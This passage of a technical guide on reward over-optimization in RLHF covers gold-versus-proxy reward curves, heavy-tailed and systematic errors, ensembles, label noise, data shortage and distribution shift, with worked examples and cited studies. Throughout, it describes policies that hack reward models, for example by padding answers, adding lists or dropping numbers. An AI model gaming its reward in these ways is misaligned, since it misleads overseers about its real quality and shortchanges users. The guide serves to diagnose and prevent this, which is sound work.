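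In the reinforcement learning form, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The same two numbers would put it at $d \approx 20$, or about 400 nats. This isn't a forecast, because a real proxy has different coefficients under the two methods, but PPO does use far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain or loss. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore be a lot of optimization for best-of-$n$ and very little for PPO. Proxy score is a better basis for comparison. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against it, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

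Later work has explained why the square root of KL is a natural scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. For every $t > 0$, a policy that has moved by $K$ nats can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The tightest of these limits, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, is

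$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

So even a perfect proxy can't make the gold score rise faster than $1.41\,d$ when $\sigma = 1$. The theory also gives a separate upper bound, determined by the number of comparisons.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula for best-of-$n$ is only an upper bound on the distance. The formula overstates it when a model has few distinct responses. In the two-answer tap example, best-of-16 moves the policy by 1.42 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

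### What noise can and can't do to the curve

The shape of the curve helps to narrow down the error. Write the proxy score as $\hat r = g + e$, where $g$ is the gold score and $e$ the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, responses with proxy score $c$ have an average gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \hat r = c] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[g] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

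Gao and colleagues derive this variance-ratio formula. If the gold score and the error have equal variance, the ratio is one half, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement and half a point of luck. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

The invented proxy is an example of this case. Its gold score and error each have a variance of 1, so the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective raises the proxy score by $2d$ and the gold score by $d$, which gives $\alpha = 1$. The $\beta$ term then measures how far the gold score falls below the gain of $d$ expected with noise alone.

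| $d$ | KL (nats) | $n$ | Proxy score | Gold score with noise alone | Gold score on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 8 | 4 | 0 |

(Best-of-$n$ would get slightly less than the proxy and noise-alone columns show.)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the result beyond normal distributions. If quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme errors are at least exponentially rare), enough optimization can raise the gold score to any level. A lasting fall therefore requires errors that are heavy-tailed or that depend on the quality of the response.

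Heavy-tailed errors are harmful because a policy can favor responses with extreme errors while its KL divergence stays small. Suppose that errors above $x$ have probability $1/x^3$, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With normal errors of the same variance, the same gain would require 150 nats. The gold score doesn't change, since responses with huge errors are no better than others. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, keeping only responses above a proxy-score threshold returns the average gold score to its starting level as the threshold rises.

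When the proxy's error is independent of quality, favoring high proxy scores can't push the average gold score below its starting level, because a better response is always more likely to clear any given proxy score. If the gold score does fall below that level, either the error depends on quality or the optimizer damaged the model.

This happened in an experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which also used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The two were correlated on the starting policy's responses, but after training without a KL penalty, the median true reward over five runs fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Noise that is independent of quality can't explain that drop, no matter how heavy-tailed it is.

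### What bends the curve

Systematic error doesn't always produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let error and quality be correlated but keep them jointly normal. For high proxy scores, the gold score then changes with the proxy at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Cov}(g,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,e)}$$

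This is a constant. A strongly negative covariance can make it negative, but then the gold score falls from the start. Light-tailed error produces a rise followed by a fall only if the relation between error and quality changes as the policy moves.

Gao and colleagues suspect that this happened in their runs. Making answers longer might help at first, as it did in the training pairs, but past some point it only adds error. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to such failures outside the training distribution, and the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise. They didn't test this interpretation of the fit separately.

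The error doesn't even have to be biased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error's variance is 4 for responses within one standard deviation of mean quality and zero for all others. They state that the average quality of the selected responses ends up back at zero. By direct calculation, however, the average is 0.74 for responses with a proxy score above 1, falls to 0.34 for those above 3, and then climbs slowly toward 1 as the cutoff rises. Their point still holds because the gains level off. The example also shows that unbiased, light-tailed error can cause a temporary fall in quality if mediocre responses get the noisiest scores.

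Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed by examining two open ones. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to text from a chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 points. They therefore attribute the fall in Gao's experiment to systematic error, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare exploits.

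Deliberately adding heavy tails to the proxy reward can make the score from a stronger reward model fall. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the extreme scores enormous. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons depends only on the ranking, so it can't reveal this problem.

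Best-of-$n$ also depends only on the ranking, so a company that sees the gold score fall under PPO can run best-of-$n$ with the same proxy to narrow down the cause. If the gold score falls there as well, the proxy ranks responses wrongly. If it keeps rising until best-of-$n$ reaches the same proxy score as PPO, the cause is more likely to be a few huge rewards or the PPO run itself. The comparison fails if best-of-$n$ can't reach that proxy score with a practical number of samples.

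The correlation between proxy and gold scores on the optimized policy's responses is a poor test for over-optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it goes to zero even when optimization is working. In the invented example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all responses but only 0.27 among those with a proxy score above 4, because selection removes most of the variation in the proxy. Those responses still average 2.2 on the gold score.

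### Proxy size and policy size

In Gao and colleagues' runs, larger proxies withstood more optimization. As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while $\alpha$ under PPO hardly changed. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels also slows over-optimization, though Wang and colleagues note that the gains shrink from round to round.

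In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a proxy's agreement with the gold model on a fixed set of pairs didn't predict how well it would hold up when policies were trained against it. The paper repeated the design for creative writing, using a gold model with 32 billion parameters trained on votes on Reddit stories. The proxies were language models that compared two stories, and some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies reached a higher peak gold score when trained against the judges that answered immediately. The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the lower scores.

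Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger, more capable policy exploited the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Raychev and colleagues found more mixed results. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, and that of a 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. Two smaller policies peaked only near the end of the run, at about step 460. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies just did better. The larger policies' earlier peaks under the reasoning judge look like faster exploitation, but the two studies measure training progress differently.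 Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a policy that moves further per step will peak earlier even if the peak lies at the same KL divergence. Two policy sizes in one study and four in the other are also too few to settle whether larger policies exploit the reward faster.

### What the KL penalty changes

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same distance from the initial policy. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a smaller distance, which helps if that distance is near where the gold score peaks. A stronger penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, without a measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

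Laidlaw and colleagues' results are compatible with this. With the best KL coefficient they tried, the median true reward was 16.81, slightly above the starting policy's 16.37 and far above the 9.16 without a penalty. They argue for a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster for responses that the starting policy would almost never write. With that penalty, the median was 16.94, but the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. They didn't compare either penalty with stopping the unpenalized run early.

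A weaker KL penalty can also raise the gold score. Raychev and colleagues tried five KL coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest produced the highest gold score. According to smoothed logs, that policy had moved only about 0.9 nats at its peak, and the policy with the largest coefficient had moved less than 0.1. These runs were probably still on the rising part of the curve, where a strong penalty only holds back improvement. So if a company weakens the penalty and the gold score rises, over-optimization wasn't its problem at that point.

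### When the gold model is wrong

This design defines the goal as a high score from the gold model, so it can't detect labelers who reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation. If labelers preferred long answers, a gold model trained on their choices would reward padding too, and the curve wouldn't show the problem.

The gold model can also make mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers wrongly described a pothole, but the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, a sponge. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on their own "true" reward model, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

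Raychev and colleagues checked their gold model against a much larger judge from the same model family. Among the best policies according to the gold model, the larger judge preferred those trained by immediate-answer judges to those trained by reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. In one of the settings that the gold model rated highly, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by an immediate-answer judge began with the same line.

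## Testing for too little preference data

A company whose model pads its repair advice may suspect that it collected too few comparisons. It can test this by retraining on half of the comparisons it has and seeing how much worse the result gets, which costs less than collecting twice as many.

If too little preference data is causing the failure, the reward model should have low accuracy on held-out comparisons, or accuracy that varies a lot between training runs. Reward models trained on different halves of the data should rank responses differently, and adding comparisons from the same source should reduce the failure.

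A shortage can also lead to reward hacking. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a minimal case with three possible responses, where a good response appears in most of the comparisons and a poor one in hardly any. If their true rewards differ by 1, the poor response still wins a single comparison 27% of the time, and no other data contradicts that result. They prove that DPO and several related methods can then end up favoring the poor response. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Such cases exist at every dataset size, because the failure depends on how often the poor response appears, not on the total number of comparisons. Training can also make a good response rarer than it was before if that response loses its only comparison. Staying close to the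 reference policy doesn't reliably prevent either problem.

### The learning curve

To draw a learning curve, the company trains reward models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its comparisons, then tests them on the same held-out set. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using labels from their gold model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold score. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Larger reward models generally improved faster, but they didn't need much less data to pass that threshold. The team notes that some of its other internal results contradict this last finding, so 2,000 is not a general minimum.

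A reward model can also do badly because it trained for too few steps. Gao and colleagues distinguished this from having too little data by training on the same comparisons repeatedly. Random guessing gives a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 to 0.655. The extra passes did not change the gold score, but the extra comparisons raised it substantially. A company can repeat the first half of this experiment at little cost by training longer on the data it already has.

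After the threshold, accuracy grows slowly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models at Anthropic on crowdworkers' comparisons. For the comparisons about helpfulness, they found roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^4}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. The curves looked quite different for a dataset of comparisons between summaries, so a company has to measure its own.

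A rising accuracy curve is weak evidence of too little data, because a logarithm never levels off and almost any reward model would improve with more data, whatever caused the failure. Plotting the failure rate against the amount of data is more informative. The company can run best-of-$n$ sampling against each of its reward models and count how often the winning answer omits the instruction to shut off the water. If that rate falls steadily as the data grow, more comparisons will probably help. If accuracy rises but the rate doesn't change, the cause is probably what the reward model learns or what the labelers prefer. The rate may even rise if the labelers favor long answers.

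The added comparisons must also be of the same kind as the old ones. Bai and colleagues trained policies on two datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from their first model. The other mixed these in equal parts with responses picked by best-of-$n$ sampling and responses from policies that had already gone through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. So if a company collects 10,000 new comparisons from its current policy and the model improves, the improvement may come from the new kind of response rather than the larger number of comparisons.

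### How much gain the data can support

Aouad and colleagues measured how the gold score of an optimized policy depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The team used a single model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-$n$ sampling on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

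This peak gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. A formula based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula. With the larger proxies, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels had no noise. The very slow growth is therefore well supported, but the square root is less certain. Because the datasets grew by adding prompts, the result doesn't show what happens when a company adds comparisons on the prompts it already has.

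The same paper derives an upper bound that explains the slow growth. It assumes that the gold scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each response is a candidate answer to any given prompt with probability $p$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses. On average, at most $2pM$ of these are candidates for a new prompt, and the data contain no information about the others. The best a policy can do is to pick the best of those $2pM$ candidates, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Together with the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a policy that moves by $K$ nats, this gives

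$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The following table works this out for $p = 0.01$, an arbitrary value.

| Comparisons | $\log(1+2pM)$ | Limit set by the data | Limit with a budget of 3 nats | Limit with a budget of 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ | 2.4σ | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | 2.4σ | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | 2.4σ | 4.0σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ | 2.4σ | 4.0σ |

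Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from about 3.6σ to 4.2σ. But if the KL penalty holds the policy to 3 nats, the gain can't exceed about 2.4σ, however much data there is. A company with a strong penalty may therefore see a nearly flat learning curve and conclude that it had enough comparisons, when the penalty was limiting the gain. Repeating the test with a weaker penalty would show this. Even with the strong penalty, more data can still bring a policy closer to the 2.4σ limit.

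The bound shouldn't serve as a stopping rule. If scores are independent, comparing two answers gives no information about a similar third answer, but reward models are useful because they generalize. The model behind the bound represents all of this generalization with $p$, which the experiments didn't estimate. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the team examined. The experiments used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

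### What high accuracy rules out

With too little data, a reward model learns chance patterns in its training set that don't help it predict new comparisons from the same source. High held-out accuracy therefore makes a general shortage of data unlikely, though what counts as high depends on the comparisons. One of Bai and colleagues' reward models scored 74% on held-out pairs from their first model but 67% on pairs from their latest policies, probably because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

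Average accuracy can also hide a shortage of comparisons on one topic. If a dataset has 33,000 comparisons and only eleven concern plumbing, a reward model could get every plumbing question wrong and lose only about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. A random held-out set would contain one or two plumbing pairs at most, so checking accuracy on plumbing requires labeling new pairs. Even a reward model that predicts accurately on every topic may rely on a wrong feature or reproduce the labelers' mistakes.

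### Splitting the data in half

Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and scored them with both, shifting each model's scores to average zero on a common set of responses so that they could be compared. The scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model's scores fell below the first's.

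The second reward model does not reflect the chance patterns in the first half of the data, so the gap indicates how far the policy exploited them. Suppose the reward model trained on one half of the company's data scores the long tap answer 1.1 above the short one, and the model trained on the other half scores it 0.4 above. Training against the first with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of long answers from 10% to 50%, as before. The average score then rises by 0.44 on the first reward model and by 0.16 on the second. The gap of 0.28 is a warning, but the score still improves on the second reward model. On the intended goal, where the long answer is worse by 1.0, the average falls by 0.4.

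Comparing reward models trained on the two halves can miss an error because both halves contain the same labelers' mistakes, and Bai and colleagues warn that their two reward models may fail in the same way. The comparison can even miss a shortage of data. If neither half has enough plumbing pairs to teach a reward model what a correct repair looks like, both models may judge answers by length instead. They will then agree, although more data would correct them. The learning curve can reveal this kind of shortage.

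Random variation in training can also produce a gap. The company can measure this by training two reward models on the *same* half with different random seeds. Only the part of the original gap that exceeds the difference between these two models comes from the data. Even that part somewhat overstates the problem, since the reward model in use was trained on twice as many comparisons.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

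An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design with five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They optimized against the average score, against the lowest of the five scores, or against the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i - \bar r\big)^2$$

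With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, best-of-$n$ sampling still over-optimized the average score, but not the lowest score or the penalized one. Under PPO, preventing over-optimization of a single reward model required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. With the lowest or penalized score, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough.

If penalizing disagreement among the reward models removes the padding, the policy was exploiting errors that differed between them, the kind a shortage of data would produce. But the five members trained on the same comparisons, so they can also share errors. If the long answer happened to win eight of the eleven plumbing pairs, all five learned from that accident and may agree on it. Training each member on a different random subset would expose more of these accidents, but would make the members somewhat less accurate.

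Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, for 25 reward models per task and size. On two datasets of human comparisons, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet when scoring the same 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different ones first more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed scored each other's top responses too highly. Bai and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the exploitation, because their two halves started from models pretrained on the same data.

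Disagreement between reward models also grew as RLHF changed the policy's responses. A company should therefore measure disagreement on held-out responses from the original source before measuring it on the policy's new ones. If the reward models disagree even on the held-out responses, that suggests too little preference data or noisy labels. If they disagree only on the new responses, distribution shift is more likely.

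Agreement among reward models doesn't prove that a score is right. In Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists, so the labelers showed no preference for them. After RLHF against an ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to leave out numbers. All the models in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so averaging the scores didn't prevent them.

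The arithmetic of shared errors is simple. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each member's error as $c + u_j$, where all members share $c$ and each has its own independent $u_j$. With $J$ members, the variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement $D$ are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

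An ensemble of five members with no shared error and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 1$ has a disagreement of 0.8, and the error variance of its average is 0.2. If the members also share an error with variance 1, and $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is reduced to 0.1, the disagreement falls tenfold to 0.08, but the error variance rises about fivefold to 1.02. Adding members doesn't help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

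Analyzing the members' scores alone can't reveal the shared error, because the scores would be the same if every padded answer were truly better by some amount and every member's error were smaller by that amount. The company needs an outside measure, such as ratings from plumbers. Afrin and Shihab add that random error in this measure looks exactly like an error shared by all members, so they recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

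### Label noise looks like a shortage

Random labeling mistakes produce most of the same symptoms. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, a perfect reward model would match only 75% of held-out labels, and one that picks the better answer 80% of the time would match $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25$, or 65%. The flips also halve the margin by which one kind of answer beats another in the training data. When the two kinds win about equally often, estimating a margin half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. Noise also makes ensemble members disagree more. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the variance between members was already much higher at the start of policy training when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

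Random noise mostly averages out, so more comparisons help here as well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels replaced by random ones still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. With only random labels, it scored 53.2%, close to chance. Aouad and colleagues found that the $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern still held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, although the fit was somewhat looser. They suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

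To tell label noise from a shortage of data, the company can have five labelers judge each of several hundred held-out pairs and take the majority vote as the correct label. If the reward model's accuracy is much higher on these labels than on labels from a single labeler, noise in the test set made the model look worse than it was. If the labelers nearly always agree and the reward model still does badly, noise isn't the explanation.

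Software that flags suspicious labels is a poor substitute. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such a program on five public datasets and estimated noise rates from 1.4% to 47.8%. The estimate was 39% for HH-RLHF, which contains the comparisons Bai and colleagues collected. If 39% of those labels were random errors, no reward model could predict more than 61% of them, but Bai and colleagues correctly predicted about 72% of the helpfulness comparisons. The program probably flagged many labels that were merely hard to predict.

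Pan and colleagues also point out that labeling errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Extra comparisons on those prompts will cancel out the errors only if labelers err in both directions.

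## Testing for distribution shift

A reward model trained on plenty of accurate comparisons can still fail if the policy now produces responses unlike the ones in those comparisons. If so, the reward model should agree with labelers about old responses but disagree with them about current ones, and the disagreement should grow with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A general shortage of data or noisy labels would lower agreement on the old responses too.

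*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new game-playing agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

### Shift in prompts and shift in responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In prompt shift, the prompts differ from those in the training comparisons, for instance because users of the home-repair model start asking about solar panels. In response shift, the prompts are the same but the responses come from a different distribution. Training alone causes response shift because it is meant to change what the policy writes.

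To separate prompt shift from response shift, researchers can change only the prompts or only the responses while keeping everything else the same, including the judges. For prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with the same labelers judging both. For response shift, they kept the prompts from a chat dataset and generated new responses with another model, before and after that model's preference-based fine-tuning.

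LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested all four combinations. They took a reward model trained on English summaries and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| | English summaries | Translated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English posts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
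| Translated posts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Translating the posts lowered the reward model's performance by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Some of the larger drop may come from translation errors that made good summaries worse. But the reward model was also more sensitive to changes in the summaries than in the posts when the team inserted, deleted and replaced words at random.

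That second experiment also showed that a reward model's confidence is a poor warning of distribution shift. When the team damaged the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Confidence fell far enough to match accuracy only when the responses were close to nonsense. A policy in the middle of training still writes fluent text, so the reward model is probably overconfident when it scores that text.

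A company can fill in the same table with its own data. If agreement with labelers falls on the current policy's responses to old prompts, the responses have shifted. If agreement falls on the reference policy's responses to new prompts, the prompts have shifted.

### Labeling the policy's current responses

For the basic test, the company picks several checkpoints at increasing KL divergence, has each write two responses to the same held-out prompts, and asks labelers to choose between them. The labelers should follow the original instructions and not know which checkpoint wrote each response. The batch should also include some old pairs, because labelers' standards may have changed since the first round. The company then calculates how often the original reward model agrees with the labelers at each checkpoint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 70% to 65%, it needs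 about 1,400 pairs per checkpoint.

Pairs from a single checkpoint can miss the reward model's most important error. If 90% of the current policy's tap answers are long, 81% of its pairs contain two long answers. A reward model that overrates length will overrate both, so it can still rank them correctly. The company should also label pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then compare the current policy's win rate in those labels with the win rate the reward model predicts.

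In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues compared crowdworkers' preferences between snapshots of a policy with the reward model's predictions. The crowdworkers found that the policy improved a lot during training, but their preferences didn't match the predictions. The team attributes a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

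Looking at the scores requires no new labels and can show where labels would be most useful. Bai and colleagues compared the scores of an earlier policy's responses with those of the responses in their training comparisons. The policy's helpfulness scores were in the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were in the extreme upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. Around the same time, many of the team's policies were recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

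When collecting the harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the *more harmful* of two responses to explore the model's weaknesses, so conversations rarely continued from a good answer. The reward model could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but they contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

Automatic shift detectors need more caution. LeVine and colleagues propose one that uses only the two scores in a pair:

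$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

A high $S$ is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text. In comparisons between a pair with translated summaries and an ordinary pair, $S$ was higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time. But $S$ falls as the scores rise, and policy training raises the scores, so text from a policy that exploits the reward model will look more familiar by this measure.

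Distribution shift doesn't always do harm. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with an AI judge's scores as the reward and compared every reward with an answer key. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 responses, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of the gap widening. The policy's answers changed, but the reward remained about as accurate as before. It might have become less accurate in a longer run.

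### When later pairs are harder to rank

Agreement can fall without any harmful shift, because a better policy produces pairs of responses that are closer in quality. This probably explains why the reward model from Bai and colleagues was less accurate on pairs from their latest policies. It had trained on other pairs from those policies, so their responses were familiar.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, shows how much a reward model's agreement with labelers depends on the quality gap between responses. Labelers chose the better response and rated how much better it was. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better", and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or unsure. As Meta's models improved, near-ties made up a growing share of the comparisons.

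Suppose the four categories make up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% of a later one. With Meta's accuracies, overall agreement falls from 67.9% to 62.0%, even though the reward model's accuracy within each category is unchanged.

The company can control for differences in the quality gap between paired responses by having labelers rate the size of each preference, calculating agreement within each size category, and averaging the categories with the same weights at every checkpoint. The ratings must come from labelers because a reward model that scores the current responses incorrectly will also get the gaps between them wrong.

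Another control compares the reward model with a second labeler on the same pairs. Suppose labelers make independent random errors at the same rate on every pair in a batch. If two labelers agree with each other at rate $a$, and the reward model agrees with one labeler at rate $m$, then the rate $p$ at which the reward model picks the response that most labelers would prefer satisfies

$$2p - 1 = \frac{2m-1}{\sqrt{2a-1}}$$

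Here is how this works with invented agreement rates.

| | Labelers agree with each other | Reward model agrees with a labeler | Reward model picks the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs | 73% | 72% | 82% |
| Current pairs, harder to rank | 62% | 65% | 81% |
| Current pairs, equally hard | 73% | 65% | 72% |

The reward model's agreement with a labeler falls by seven points in both the middle and bottom rows. Nearly all of the drop in the middle row comes from harder pairs, but in the bottom row the reward model has become worse at judging the responses. The formula is only approximate because real batches mix easy and hard pairs.

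A control that takes more work is to train a second reward model on the same number of comparisons, with some of the old pairs replaced by current ones. If the second model does no better than the original on held-out current pairs, those pairs are probably just hard. If it does much better, the original was trained on too few responses like these.

### Why more of the old data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward model can't represent the true reward, distribution shift does harm that even unlimited comparisons from the reference policy wouldn't fix. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification.

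Write $\mathcal{L}_\pi(r)$ for the expected loss of reward model $r$ on pairs from policy $\pi$. Unlimited old data leads to the reward model $r_{\text{old}}$ with the lowest loss on the reference policy's pairs. Training the current policy requires the reward model $r_{\text{now}}$ with the lowest loss on the current policy's pairs. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(r_{\text{old}}) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(r_{\text{now}})$$

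The two sides are equal if the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, because the true reward is then the best fit for both policies. This also requires the reference policy to give some probability to every response the current policy can produce, which language models do because they give every response some probability. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, training will favor accuracy on the responses that were common in its training data over accuracy on rarer ones.

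Suppose repair answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Nearly all the reference policy's answers are shorter than 300 words, so the best fit adds points for every word, however many comparisons the company collects. If the comparisons came from a policy that writes 600 to 900 words, the best fit would subtract points for every word. A more flexible reward model could learn the whole curve from the old data if it contained enough long answers, even if they were a small share of the total. For that model, the shift does harm because there is too little data on long answers.

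The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how badly misspecified real reward models are. Those models are large networks that can fit complicated functions, whereas Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a network of only four hidden units, which learned a bumpy reward over two-dimensional actions. As the policy moved, the network's accuracy on the current policy's actions dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell.

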